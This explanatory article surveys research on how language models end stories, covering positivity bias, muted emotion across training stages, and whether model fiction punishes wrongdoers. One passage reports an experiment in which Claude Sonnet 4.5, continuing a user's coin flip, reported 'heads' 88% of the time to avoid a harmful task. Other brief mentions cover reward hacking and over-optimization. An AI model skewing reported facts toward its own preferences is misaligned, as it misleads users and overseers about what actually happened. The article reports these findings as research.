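# Retribution and villainy in language-model story generation and role-play

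## How language models write stories and what retribution means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write fiction on request. Suppose a user asks for a short story about a man who cheats his business partner. The cheat may go to jail, be ruined by a warehouse fire unrelated to the fraud, or repent and pay the money back, or his partner may simply forgive him. Going to jail is a comeuppance ending, in which the wrongdoer suffers a harm that the story presents as deserved for the wrong. The fire may also count, depending on whether the story presents it as deserved, but repentance and forgiveness do not.

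A reader who sees cheats go to jail in many of a language model's stories may suspect that the model likes punishing wrongdoers. Whether the suspicion makes sense depends on how the model produces such endings and on what it would mean for a model to like punishment.

### From predicting text to answering requests

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole story is the product of the steps:

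P(story | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The ending a language model writes is one sample from many possible endings. Given the same prompt twice, a model may send a character who cheats to jail in one story and let the character go free in the other. Early words strongly affect the ending. For example, if an auditor appears on the first page, the story is more likely to end with the cheat in jail. A single story is therefore poor evidence about a model, and finding out how it treats cheats requires counting endings over many runs.

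The probabilities come from training. In the first phase, pre-training, developers feed the model the beginnings of documents (books, news articles, code, forum threads) and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to the text that came next. A model that has gone through only this phase is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example similar to the cheating partner. The base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a passage in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference. David secretly wants the same job and writes a lukewarm letter, which leaves her with little chance of getting it. The passage ends without David suffering any consequences. One passage can't show how often base models leave betrayal unpunished, but it does show that to continue such a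 text well, a model has to represent what Linda and David believe and want, and what sort of author is writing about them.

A base model has no fixed author to represent. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes a view it calls the simulator picture, in which the model averages over many possible characters behind a text, some much more likely than others. The cheat is more likely to be sentenced if the story opens like a court report, and more likely to repent if it opens like a sermon.

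Most users interact only with an assistant, which developers make by post-training a base model. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), post-training usually includes fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training the model to follow a written specification of how it should behave.

Fine-tuning is usually the first step after pretraining. Developers collect conversations in which an assistant answers well and train the model to predict those answers, just as it earlier learned to predict novels. If the collection includes stories, the model learns what kind of story an assistant writes when a user asks for one.

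In preference training, people, or other models used in their place, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses these pairs to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Alternatively, developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores in the next kind of training.

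In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a reward model or from a mechanical check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. A reward model trained on people's choices can score forgiveness above jail if those people preferred it, but a check on sums cannot, at least not directly.

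The order of these stages varies between developers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the training of the conversational version of Olmo 3, an open model family, as fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Apertus 1.5, another open model, goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, followed by a final alignment stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses the copies of these models that their developers released after each stage. With such copies, a researcher could give the cheating-partner prompt to each one and see at which stage, if any, the endings change.

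In published research, little of this training is aimed at fiction. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) surveys the field and finds that work on story generation relies almost entirely on prompting, with no established method of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for it. Companies may do more than they publish. Still, if post-training changes how stories end, much of the change is probably a side effect of training a model to be helpful and harmless in conversation.

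A base model and an assistant made from it might end the same story differently. The base model continues a document, which could be of any kind, while the assistant answers a request with the ending that a helpful character would offer. Much of this difference depends on the conversational format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a plain request for a poem about cats, without the markers that begin a user's turn, the model treated the request as a stray line in a programming file and filled in the rest of the file instead of writing a poem. Within the format, assistants write stories when asked, and they are known to tend towards happy endings.

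### Retribution and its neighbours

Retribution is harm that someone imposes on a wrongdoer because the wrongdoer deserves it. People harm wrongdoers for many reasons, and most of those reasons are not retributive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) adds two conditions that defenders of retribution usually accept: the harm must be in proportion to the wrong, and it must never fall on someone who does not deserve it.

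Deterrence is the easiest aim to confuse with retribution. A judge who jails the cheat so that other businessmen will keep honest books is deterring, and if a rumour of jail worked equally well, she could let him go. The encyclopedia separates the two aims with a hypothetical case. A violent offender has become too ill to hurt anyone again. The judge could send him to a tropical island of his choice, provided he sometimes poses for prison footage so that the public believes he is suffering. The footage would be enough to deter others. Many people nonetheless find the sentence unjust, and whatever objection remains after they accept all the stipulations is retributive. In the business story, the pure case of retribution would be a judge who jails the cheat even though he is dying, nobody will hear of it and nobody's money will be any safer.

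Revenge is personal. The cheated partner smashes up the man's new shop because she was the one he cheated. The philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the encyclopedia, held that an avenger takes pleasure in the other person's suffering, whereas a retributive punisher need not feel anything, or may feel pleasure at justice being done.

Spite is harming someone even though doing so also leaves oneself worse off. A neighbour whom the man never cheated spends her savings to undercut his prices, content to be poorer as long as he is poorer still. Raihani (2021), in *Punishment isn't about the common good*, considers the hypothesis that punishment began as this kind of spite, which can evolve because it leaves the spiteful party relatively better off. Sadism is enjoying the harm itself. A prison guard who knows nothing of the fraud keeps the man awake at night because the guard enjoys watching him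 suffer.

These motives mix in practice. *Themes of Revenge* (Neuman, Erez and colleagues, 2022), which presents a program for detecting vengeful writing, treats sadism as a component of revenge and defines sadism as the offender's humiliation plus the avenger's pleasure. Someone can pay to hurt a cheat out of either retribution or spite. To tell which, one would have to check whether the same person also pays to hurt people who have done nothing wrong. *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, an experiment with 1,959 people, tried to separate three things that a punisher might care about: the payoffs, the wrongdoer's suffering, and whether the wrongdoer understands the reason for it.

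A retributive disposition is a stable tendency to make wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it, even when this leaves the punisher worse off and brings no future benefit. A single act of punishment is almost never enough to show this disposition, because several motives would have produced the same act.

### Poetic justice

It is harder to say whether the warehouse fire counts as retribution than whether the jail does, because nobody in the story punishes the cheat. He loses everything because a beam falls and a lamp tips over.

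Philosophers have a version of this puzzle. Michael Moore, probably the best-known modern retributivist, argues that it is good in itself for the guilty to get what they deserve. Mitchell Berman points out that this claim can be read in two ways. It could mean that the act of punishing is good in itself, or that it is good for the wrongdoer to *suffer* on account of the wrong, with punishment only the usual means. An accidental fire doesn't satisfy the first reading, because it isn't an act of punishment. It comes closer to satisfying the second, because the wrongdoer suffers, but the fire doesn't happen on account of the fraud.

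In fiction, an accident can be a kind of punishment. If a fire harms a man who cheats, the author may have put it in the story because he cheats. This is poetic justice, the convention by which a plot gives characters what they deserve, often through an accident or an irony that no character intended. Raney and Bryant (2002), in *Moral Judgment and Crime Drama*, suggest that all drama shares one underlying story, in which every injustice leads to some restoration of justice. They count even a crime without consequences as a statement about justice, since viewers notice that nothing happened.

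Writers may keep to this convention partly because audiences like it. The psychologist Dolf Zillmann's disposition theory holds that people enjoy a story most when characters they like do well and characters they dislike do badly. OnFiction's *Enjoying Characters Who Behave Well* (2011) quotes his description of each member of the audience as "a moral monitor". How much punishment people enjoy seems to change with age. In a 1975 experiment that Raney and Bryant recount, children watched one of three versions of a fairy tale, in which the retaliation was too mild, fair or too severe. Four-year-olds enjoyed the tale more the harsher the retaliation was, while seven- and eight-year-olds liked the fair version best. In *Comeuppance* (2007), the critic William Flesch offers an evolutionary explanation for this taste for punishment. Wall's *The Biology of Literary Affect* (2010) summarizes him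 as arguing that humans will give up something of their own to punish the selfish, that they admire others who do so, and that fiction draws on both inclinations. Flesch thinks the pleasure lies mostly in anticipation. He argues that Shylock must leave the stage once he has been punished, because only a sadist would enjoy watching the punishment continue.

Both theories concern human audiences, so they bear on models only indirectly. If readers have favored such endings for centuries, the text that base models learn to predict contains a great many of them. A model could reproduce the convention because it is common, as it might the opening "once upon a time", without any attachment to justice.

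### Author, character and assistant

A kind author can write a vengeful character. A novelist who opposes prisons and forgives everyone who wronged her can still write a cheated partner who makes a long, cold and convincing plan to destroy the man who robbed her. Readers don't infer from this that the novelist is dangerous. Conversely, an author can write a gentle, forgiving heroine and still have the plot kill off everyone who was rude to her.

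In a language model, such a tendency might lie at three levels. The author level is how the story is told, including who comes to harm and whether the story presents that harm as deserved. The character level is what a character does within the story. The assistant level is how the model acts when it is not writing fiction, for instance when a user asks it to help settle a real dispute. Marks and colleagues make a similar distinction. They imagine a model acting out a story like *Breaking Bad*, in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt without ever having planned to. The corruption comes from the narrative, or from an implicit author behind it.

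Some evidence suggests that the levels differ inside a model as well as in theory. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, in three settings: answering as the assistant, playing an assigned role, and writing a story with characters. The study broke the model's internal activity into features, directions that often match a recognizable concept, and compared which were active in each setting. At the three depths examined, the assistant and story settings shared only 1, 7 and 4 features, while the assistant and role-play settings shared 30, 44 and 24. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was almost always active for the assistant and for all four assigned roles. In stories, features for the assistant's traits were almost entirely inactive.

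If this holds more widely, a villain that a model plays in conversation differs from one it narrates and is closer to the assistant. However, the roles in the experiment were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, so it did not test whether the assistant's traits persist as strongly when the model plays a murderer. Danilov and colleagues confirmed their main findings on a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

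Other results show that one level can influence another. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide which of two tasks the model will get. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They cut the text off just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favoured the preferred task across many variants, while the base model usually gave both outcomes about even odds. The user flipped the coin, so the assistant had no control over how it landed, yet the assistant's preferences shaped the result, which is the kind of thing an author decides. An assistant's preferences might similarly decide what happens to a cheat in a story without any character sharing them, though a coin flip is much simpler than a plot.

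Characters also influence the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that chat models fine-tuned on stories selectively pick up the behaviours of the helpful characters, whom the assistant resembles.

When a cheat goes to jail in a model's story, the punishment might reflect a plotting convention that the model learned from human authors. It might reflect the judge, whom the model has made stern because judges in fiction often are. It might reflect a disposition of the assistant, which would act in a similar spirit outside fiction. Or the model might have included the punishment because the user's prompt mentioned the police. Which of the three levels (plot, character or assistant), if any, is the punishment evidence about?

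## Happy endings and where they come from in training

Critics often complain that fiction by language models is too positive. This complaint combines at least four traits, and a story can have any one of them without the others. In the earlier example of the man who cheats his business partner, the story has a happy outcome if the partner gets her money back and the firm recovers. It has friendly relations if most of the characters like one another, whatever happens to the firm. It has muted emotion if the narrator describes the fraud calmly. It has tidy closure if the reader knows by the end who took the money, where everyone ended up and what the moral is. If the partner dies penniless and the narrator explains that greed destroys friendship, the story has tidy closure without a happy outcome.

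Positivity bias, in the strict sense, is a model's tendency to write happier outcomes, friendlier relationships and fewer setbacks than human writers do. Muted emotion and tidy endings often appear alongside it and are easy to mistake for it, but neither is cheerful in itself.

The distinction affects what happens to the cheat. A happy outcome for his partner is compatible with the cheat going to jail, and may even require it. Friendly relations make jail less likely, because someone has to be angry enough to call the police. Tidy closure requires something to happen to him by the end, but that could be either forgiveness or a prison sentence.

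### Happy outcomes and friendly relations

The best-known evidence on story outcomes is now mostly of historical interest, because it concerns a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. For *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), Tian, Huang and colleagues collected 819 synopses of recent English-language films from Wikipedia. They left out famous films and changed the names in the titles and opening situations to keep GPT-4 from reproducing memorized plots. GPT-4 then wrote its own synopsis for each film from the genre and the altered title and opening situation.

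Sixteen people with a background in English or story analysis annotated 440 of the synopses, with three readers for each. They sorted each plot into one of seven story arcs based on a scheme by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. The arcs trace the protagonist's fortune through the story. In "man in a hole", someone well off gets into trouble and recovers. "Riches to rags" is a steady decline, and "Oedipus" is a fall, a recovery and another fall.

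Riches to rags accounted for 14.6% of the human plots and 1.3% of GPT-4's, and Oedipus for 9.3% and 1.7%. Rags to riches, a steady climb, was more common in GPT-4's plots, at 13.0% compared with 4.4% of the human plots. Man in a hole was the most common arc in both groups and accounted for more than half of GPT-4's plots.

GPT-4's characters also had an easier time before the ending. The major setback and the climax came earlier in its plots than in the human ones, and Tian and colleagues noticed that trouble often passed quickly. They also had GPT-4 pick three adjectives for the protagonist's feelings in each sentence, then looked up each adjective in a dictionary of pleasantness ratings. By this measure, the human plots were less pleasant than GPT-4's, and the gap grew from the midpoint to the end. The adjectives are weaker evidence than the arcs because a language model chose them.

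All of this concerns the protagonist. If the cheat is a minor character, his going to jail can be part of the protagonist's recovery, and a bias towards happy outcomes would not prevent it. If the cheat is the protagonist, his ruin is a riches-to-rags plot, which GPT-4 hardly ever wrote. The same bias could therefore reduce the number of ruined wrongdoers in stories about wrongdoers without reducing it in stories about their victims.

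Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, measured something closer to how friendly characters are with each other. They analyzed about 1,000 science-fiction stories by four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 168 human-written ones from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. For each story, a program drew a network linking any two characters who appear in the same short passage. A link counts as +1 if the passages the two characters share are positive in tone on average, and −1 if they are negative.

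The average link between characters in the human stories was −0.061, so slightly fewer than half of the links were positive. The models' averages ran from 0.235 (GPT-4o mini) to 0.659 (GPT-4o), so between 62% and 83% of their links were positive. Two enemies of the same character were fairly often enemies of each other in the human stories, but seldom in the models' stories.

The tone of a passage is a rough guide to a relationship, though, because it also depends on how pleasant the events are. Two friends on a leaking spaceship get a negative link, for example. The comparison also sets models from 2024 against much older human writing, so some of the difference may come from what science fiction was like when the human stories were written.

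### Tidy closure

For more recent models, most of the evidence concerns closure rather than happiness. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) started from 10,272 short stories in published books. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each one into a writing prompt that kept its main characters, situation and some of its mood. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a new story from every prompt, refusing only 24 times in total. Including the originals, the collection has 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

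There was too much text for people to annotate, so Russell and colleagues used models. GPT-5.1 filled in a form for each of 600 stories, covering features such as characters, events, setting and order of telling. It then compared the six versions of each story, without being told who wrote which, and proposed questions to distinguish the authors. The researchers removed near-duplicates, leaving 304 multiple-choice questions, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for all the stories. Five runs on the same stories gave nearly the same answers (a Krippendorff's α of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). On average, two people who answered 240 of the questions agreed with Gemini more closely than with each other.

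The models resolved the main events through a character's inner understanding or acceptance in 47% of stories, compared with 27% for the human writers. Their narrators commented on the theme in 77% of stories, compared with 52% for the human writers, and 79% of their stories had no subplots, compared with 57%. They presented the protagonist's choices as morally ambivalent in 38% of stories, compared with 59%. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found what seems to be a related tendency in stories by the smaller model GPT-4o mini.

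None of these figures measures happiness. A story in which a widow comes to accept her husband's death resolves inwardly but is still sad. Less ambivalence also does not mean more heroes, because Russell and colleagues report only how often the answer was mixed, not how often it was clearly positive or clearly negative.

The results could support either sparing the cheat or punishing him. A partner who accepts the loss doesn't need him to go to jail. But a story that clearly separates right from wrong, with a narrator who states the lesson, can easily present a jail sentence as deserved.

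The models' stories were not uniformly cheerful. Gemini's had the tidiest endings of the five models but also the bleakest settings, 88% of which were tagged "bleak and oppressive." Claude's plots escalated least and tended to close quietly, often with an epilogue. GPT-5.4 tended to leave reconciliations partial or ambiguous.

Russell and colleagues also list the 30 features that most reliably separate human from model stories, and whether the story ends happily is not among them. Perhaps none of the 304 questions covered it, or perhaps the difference was too small, or too uneven across the five models, to make the list. The prompts may also have hidden a difference, since a prompt that conveys the mood of a grim original leaves a model less room to make the story happier. StoryScope therefore doesn't establish whether the models of 2026 share GPT-4's bias towards happy outcomes.

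A tidy story also tends to give its ending away. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, built a measure of this that they call 100-Endings. They stop a story after a given sentence and have one model, Qwen3-32B, guess the ending 100 separate times. Another model compares each guess with what actually follows, and counts it as a miss unless the events match. For sentence i,

no-rate(i) = (number of guesses after sentence i that miss) / 100

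and the score of the story is the average over the sentences between 10% and 99% of the way through. A high score means that the ending stays hard to guess.

Short stories from *The New Yorker* scored 0.765 on average, two collections of amateur stories scored 0.693 and 0.656, and stories by ten leading models scored 0.630, only just below the lower-scoring amateur collection. The difference is clearer in the last fifth of the text, where the guesses still missed 61% of the time for *The New Yorker*, 31% and 38% for the amateur collections, and 22% for the models.

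Unhappy endings can be as predictable as happy ones. A tragedy whose hero is plainly doomed from the second page would score low on 100-Endings. The guesser is also a language model, which may give it an unfair advantage with stories by other models. For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), D K and Hatzel had ten models write stories from prompts on a Reddit writing forum. When they compared a model's story with one by a human and one by a model, the human's was the closer match at most 17% of the time. Sui and colleagues checked their measure against five expert readers, who rated the tension of six stories. The readers' ranking agreed fairly well with the measure's (a rank correlation of 0.66), but six stories is a small sample.

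### What changes at each stage of training

The studies of film plots, character networks, narrative choices and tension all used fully trained models, so they can't show where the differences come from. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its training, using the base model and the versions released after fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

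The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from workshops in which people wrote to a prompt, and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. Li and colleagues cut each story off at 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its length and had each version of the model continue it five times. The rest of the original story served as the human continuation.

They measured how evenly the topic moves from sentence to sentence, how much style varies, and how often various emotions appear. Emotion bears most directly on positivity. A classifier gave each sentence one of 28 labels, such as anger, joy or neutral, and the researchers grouped the labels into families. For the *New Yorker* stories, these were the percentages of sentences in the main families:

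| | Human | Base model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Threat and anxiety | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

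Neutral sentences gained the most, and make up 45% of the finished model's text compared with 29% of the human continuations. The emotion is muted rather than cheerful. Warmth is slightly below the human level, while sadness and anxiety are slightly above it, which is the opposite of what a simple bias towards happiness should produce.

The emotion family that shrank most is conflict, which covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. People usually feel these emotions towards someone who has done wrong. A model could drop them from a story about a cheater without making the story any happier.

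Most of the drop in conflict came during fine-tuning, and most of the drop in surprise came during DPO. Reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it scored things like math and code rather than prose. Topics also moved more evenly with each stage up to DPO, with no further change after that. The emotional pattern held even when the model wrote only the last tenth of the story, roughly the ending. In that part, 45% of the finished model's sentences were neutral, compared with 28% of the human ones.

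The comparison between the base model and the fine-tuned one needs a caveat because their prompts also differed. The base model received only the opening of the story and continued it. The later versions received a conversation in which they were described as fiction writers and asked to continue the story to its conclusion, at a given length and in the same style.

To test the instruction's effect, Li and colleagues put it in plain text before the opening and gave both to the base model. For the *New Yorker* stories, the share of neutral sentences rose from 13.3% to 18.8%, compared with 35.0% for the fine-tuned model. It did not rise for the other two collections. The variety of style across the *New Yorker* continuations fell by about three-quarters with the instruction alone. The instruction therefore explains much of the change in style but little of the change in emotion. This control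 left out the markers of a real conversation, which can matter a great deal, as they did for the request for a cat poem. Comparisons among the later stages don't have this problem, because the fine-tuned, DPO and final versions all received the same prompt.

The results also depend heavily on which stories the model continues. The base model's excess of conflict appears only with *The New Yorker*, where 47% of its sentences were conflict. With the workshop stories, the base model wrote 12% conflict and the humans 11%, and with StoryStar both wrote about 10%. Li and colleagues suggest that the excess comes from emotionally charged genres on the web, but then it should have appeared in the other collections too. It may instead be a quirk of how this base model handles literary prose. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged 12 very long sentences, while the human continuations averaged 56 sentences.

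In all three collections, the finished model wrote roughly half as much conflict as the human authors, or less. The rise in neutral sentences is less consistent. For StoryStar, the finished model's share of neutral sentences was almost exactly the same as the human authors' share.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with base and finished versions of three other models, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The combined share of conflict and surprise was lower in the finished version for all nine pairings of model and collection. For the *New Yorker* stories, the finished models' shares were within about two percentage points of the human authors' share, and for the other collections they stayed above it. Post-training seems to reduce conflict and surprise quite generally, but so far only Olmo has been found to write prose much calmer than a human's.

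The classifier is also open to some doubt. Li and colleagues argue that its mistakes can only make the gap look smaller, since the same classifier was used on both kinds of text. That is true if it makes the same mistakes on both. Russell and colleagues found that models convey emotion mainly through physical signs, such as a tight chest or cold sweat, in 81% of stories, compared with 38% for humans, and that models seldom name a feeling outright. Li and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on literary prose from other sources, not on the continuations. It could mistake a tight chest for a neutral detail, in which case the models' writing is less muted than the results suggest.

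### Was the bias already in human text?

A rival explanation is that models learned their optimism from people. The idea that human language leans positive is old. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) cites Boucher and Osgood's *The Pollyanna hypothesis* (1969) and Dodds and colleagues' *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2015). Zillmann's theory of what audiences enjoy is also consistent with this explanation. Man in a hole was already the most common arc among the human film plots, and GPT-4 used it even more often. Tian and colleagues describe GPT-4 as augmenting a human bias.

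The explanation fits muted emotion poorly. Olmo's base model wrote about as much conflict as the human authors, or far more, and the conflict disappeared during post-training. If Olmo had learned from human text to avoid anger and disapproval, the base model should already avoid them.

Happy outcomes are harder to judge, because post-training could turn a mild human bias into a strong one without favouring happiness. Post-training narrows the range of what a model writes. In Li and colleagues' experiment, five continuations of the same opening varied in style less than half as much after DPO as they had with the base model. Suppose that post-training only makes common choices more common, so that if a fraction p of human stories has a certain arc, the model writes that arc with a probability proportional to pᵏ, where k is greater than 1. Man in a hole, already the most common arc in human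 stories, would then take an even larger share, and its share did grow.

But this kind of narrowing can't change which of two arcs is more common, because (p₁/p₂)ᵏ is greater than 1 whenever p₁/p₂ is. Riches to rags was more than three times as common as rags to riches among the human film plots (14.6% against 4.4%), but only a tenth as common among GPT-4's plots (1.3% against 13.0%). Something besides narrowing therefore favoured rising plots over falling ones.

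The argument depends on GPT-4's base model having learned roughly the mix of arcs found in recent films, but Tian and colleagues did not test the base model. If its training text was much happier than the films, narrowing might be enough to explain the happy endings.

Tian and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning from human feedback as "one possible explanation" for the happy arcs. An accident at OpenAI shows that rewards can have this kind of effect. Researchers there trained a GPT model too heavily against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its text then ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. In one case the model broke off its story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Reward models for assistants score much more than sentiment, so any bias they create towards happy endings is probably much weaker.

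A small amount of data can also give a model a habit. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno sampled 20,000 stories from four models and found that 11 words, including the names Elias and Elara and the profession of clockmaker, occur in 88.3% of them. These words are uncommon in published literature and in pre-training data. They occur in preference data that all current models have probably learned from, though such stories are a small minority even in post-training data. The study covered names, places and jobs, not endings, but it shows that a feature can be very common in model fiction without being common in human fiction.

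If preference training does favour happy endings, the reason is probably not that readers prefer them. *LitBench* (2025) collects pairs of stories in which Reddit readers liked one more than the other. It reports that in 50 of these pairs, the preferred stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, and one that it describes played with dark themes. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that existing reward models predict people's preferences between stories poorly and tend to favour fluent ones. The cause may instead be that reward models built for assistants favour in fiction what people like in advice, such as a calm tone and a helpful conclusion. Reward models for fiction can go wrong too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a penalty for antagonists who have an instant change of heart.

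A direct test would be to classify all four Olmo versions' continuations by how things turn out for the protagonist, as Tian and colleagues did with film plots. If the happy endings come from human text, the base model should produce roughly as many as the finished one. But it is hard to get a base model to reach an ending. D K and Hatzel left the base version of a smaller Olmo out of their study because it did not write coherent stories and kept missing the word limit.

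## What happens to wrongdoers in model-written stories

To learn what happens to wrongdoers, someone has to follow each one to the end of the story and record his fate. Sorting endings by how things turn out for the protagonist would not show what becomes of a man who cheated his business partner, unless he is the protagonist.

### Five outcomes

At least five things can happen to the cheat:

- Punishment: the story ends in comeuppance, for example with him in jail.
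- Defeat: the fraud fails and he loses what he hoped to gain, but nothing worse happens. An auditor finds the false invoices, the money goes back, and he takes a job in another city.
- Reform: he comes to see that he did wrong, and stops.
- Forgiveness: his partner gives up a claim against him that she could have pressed.
- Escape: he keeps the money and nothing happens to him.

The partner can get her money back and live happily whether the cheat goes to jail, moves to another city, apologizes in tears or returns to his old job. A happy ending is hard to write only if he escapes with her money. Even if she became rich some other way, many readers would feel that something was left undone. A model with a strong positivity bias should therefore write few escapes, but the bias gives no reason to expect jail rather than an apology.

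Some stories fit more than one outcome. A thief who repents in prison has been punished and has also reformed, so it is better to answer yes or no for each outcome than to pick one. The order of the outcomes also matters. If the thief repents and then turns himself in, he reformed before he was punished, and the writer could have left the punishment out.

Accidents need a separate test for whether they count as punishment. One option is to imagine the same accident happening to an innocent character. Suppose a murderer flees across a river and drowns because he won't let go of the gold he stole. The scene makes little sense with an innocent man in his place, so the drowning counts as punishment. If the murderer instead dies in an earthquake that also kills the people he robbed, an innocent man could replace him without changing much, so the death doesn't count as punishment.

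Readers can also disagree about who did wrong. In Aesop's fable, a hardworking ant refuses to share his food with a grasshopper. Wu and Piper (2026) point out in *Lessons Without Borders?* that one reader may conclude that hard work pays off and another that those who have food should share it. The first reader would think the grasshopper deserves to go hungry, while the second would see the ant as a wrongdoer who goes unpunished. Studies that count what happens to wrongdoers therefore need several readers per story and a report of how often they agree.

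*GROVE* (2023), which presents a method for generating complex plots, includes a model-written story in which cats rule the world and humans worship them. A believer named Sarah watches some cats torment a mouse for fun and decides that her gods are tyrants. She becomes a god herself and makes the cats suffer as the humans had suffered. Then she becomes a tyrant too, and realizes too late that revenge only leads to more suffering. The cats' suffering looks like punishment when it happens, but the ending presents it as wrong. Sarah, by then a wrongdoer herself, suffers only regret. Someone coding such stories would have to record both whether a punishment occurs and whether it is still presented as justified at the end.

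### Has anyone counted?

No published study appears to have counted how often model-written stories punish their wrongdoers. A few come close.

In 1928 the folklorist Vladimir Propp broke Russian folktales down into 31 kinds of plot event, which he called functions. One of them is the punishment of the villain, so labelling model-written fairy tales with his functions is the obvious way to count how often their villains are punished. Liu and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Gervás that tested whether language models can label folktale synopses this way.

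*Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts Propp's functions to Chinese web novels and uses them to study model-written fiction. Its list of 34 functions includes the enemy's crime, a direct fight, victory or defeat, and the exposure of the enemy's deception, but not punishment. A villain who is defeated in a fight would therefore get much the same labels whether or not he is then hanged. The models tested were also poor at labelling. On passages containing ten of the functions, the best two, Qwen3 and Doubao, were only 36.4% accurate, so people would need to check any count that a model produced with this list.

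*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) measures how well readers of model-written detective stories can identify the culprit, but not what happens to the culprit afterwards. In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared characters in 200 human stories and 4,400 stories by eight models, partly on whether each character's story comes to a clear resolution. They looked only at protagonists, to keep the task manageable, so they missed most villains.

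Another approach is to ask models directly whether they believe that people generally get what they deserve, which psychologists call belief in a just world. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), a broader survey, comes closest to such a test. It gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a questionnaire on how good, safe, enticing and alive the world is. On average, the models scored below the mean of 5,171 human adults on all four scales. In a second questionnaire, all eight described the sociopolitical order as unjust.

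These answers don't suggest a belief that everyone gets what they deserve, but they may be a poor guide to the fiction models write. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also found that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated the world about as good and safe as people do, while the post-trained version rated it significantly lower. Yet post-training seems to make stories gentler, since finished models, including a Llama 3.1 model, wrote less conflict and surprise than their base versions.

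### Stories with nobody to punish

*AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, by Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers, analyses the largest body of indirect evidence, 11,800 stories that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote in January 2025. The model wrote 50 stories for each of 236 countries, in response to prompts for a 1,500-word "potential" Norwegian story, Ghanaian story and so on.

In most of the stories, someone who lives in or returns to a small town learns of a problem and solves it by organizing a festival or another community event. Often the problem is nobody's fault, such as a drought or young people forgetting the traditional dances. When there is an opponent, it may be a developer who wants to demolish the old buildings or replace an olive grove with a hotel. The community unites and withstands the threat, so the developer is at most defeated. In many of the Israeli stories,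 the opponents are neighbours who dislike friendships between Jews and Arabs. The protagonist wins them over with stories or a shared artwork, so they reform.

Even in stories about war, wrongdoers mostly go unpunished. In one Palestinian story, soldiers drive villagers from their homes into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals, people around the world protest in their support, and eventually a peace agreement lets them go home. In Rettberg and Wigers's summary, the villagers recover what they lost and nobody is held accountable for taking it. In a darker Palestinian story, soldiers attack a group of young men near some olive trees and return at the end with their rifles raised, and the conflict goes on. This ending is closer to escape than to any of the other outcomes, so even this model did not always end its stories in reconciliation.

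Rettberg and Wigers did not count the fates of wrongdoers. They read the stories from four countries closely, sampled others and used word counts for the rest. Their wider project lists the villain's death at the end of a story among the patterns to be studied. The stories are public, so someone else could do the count.

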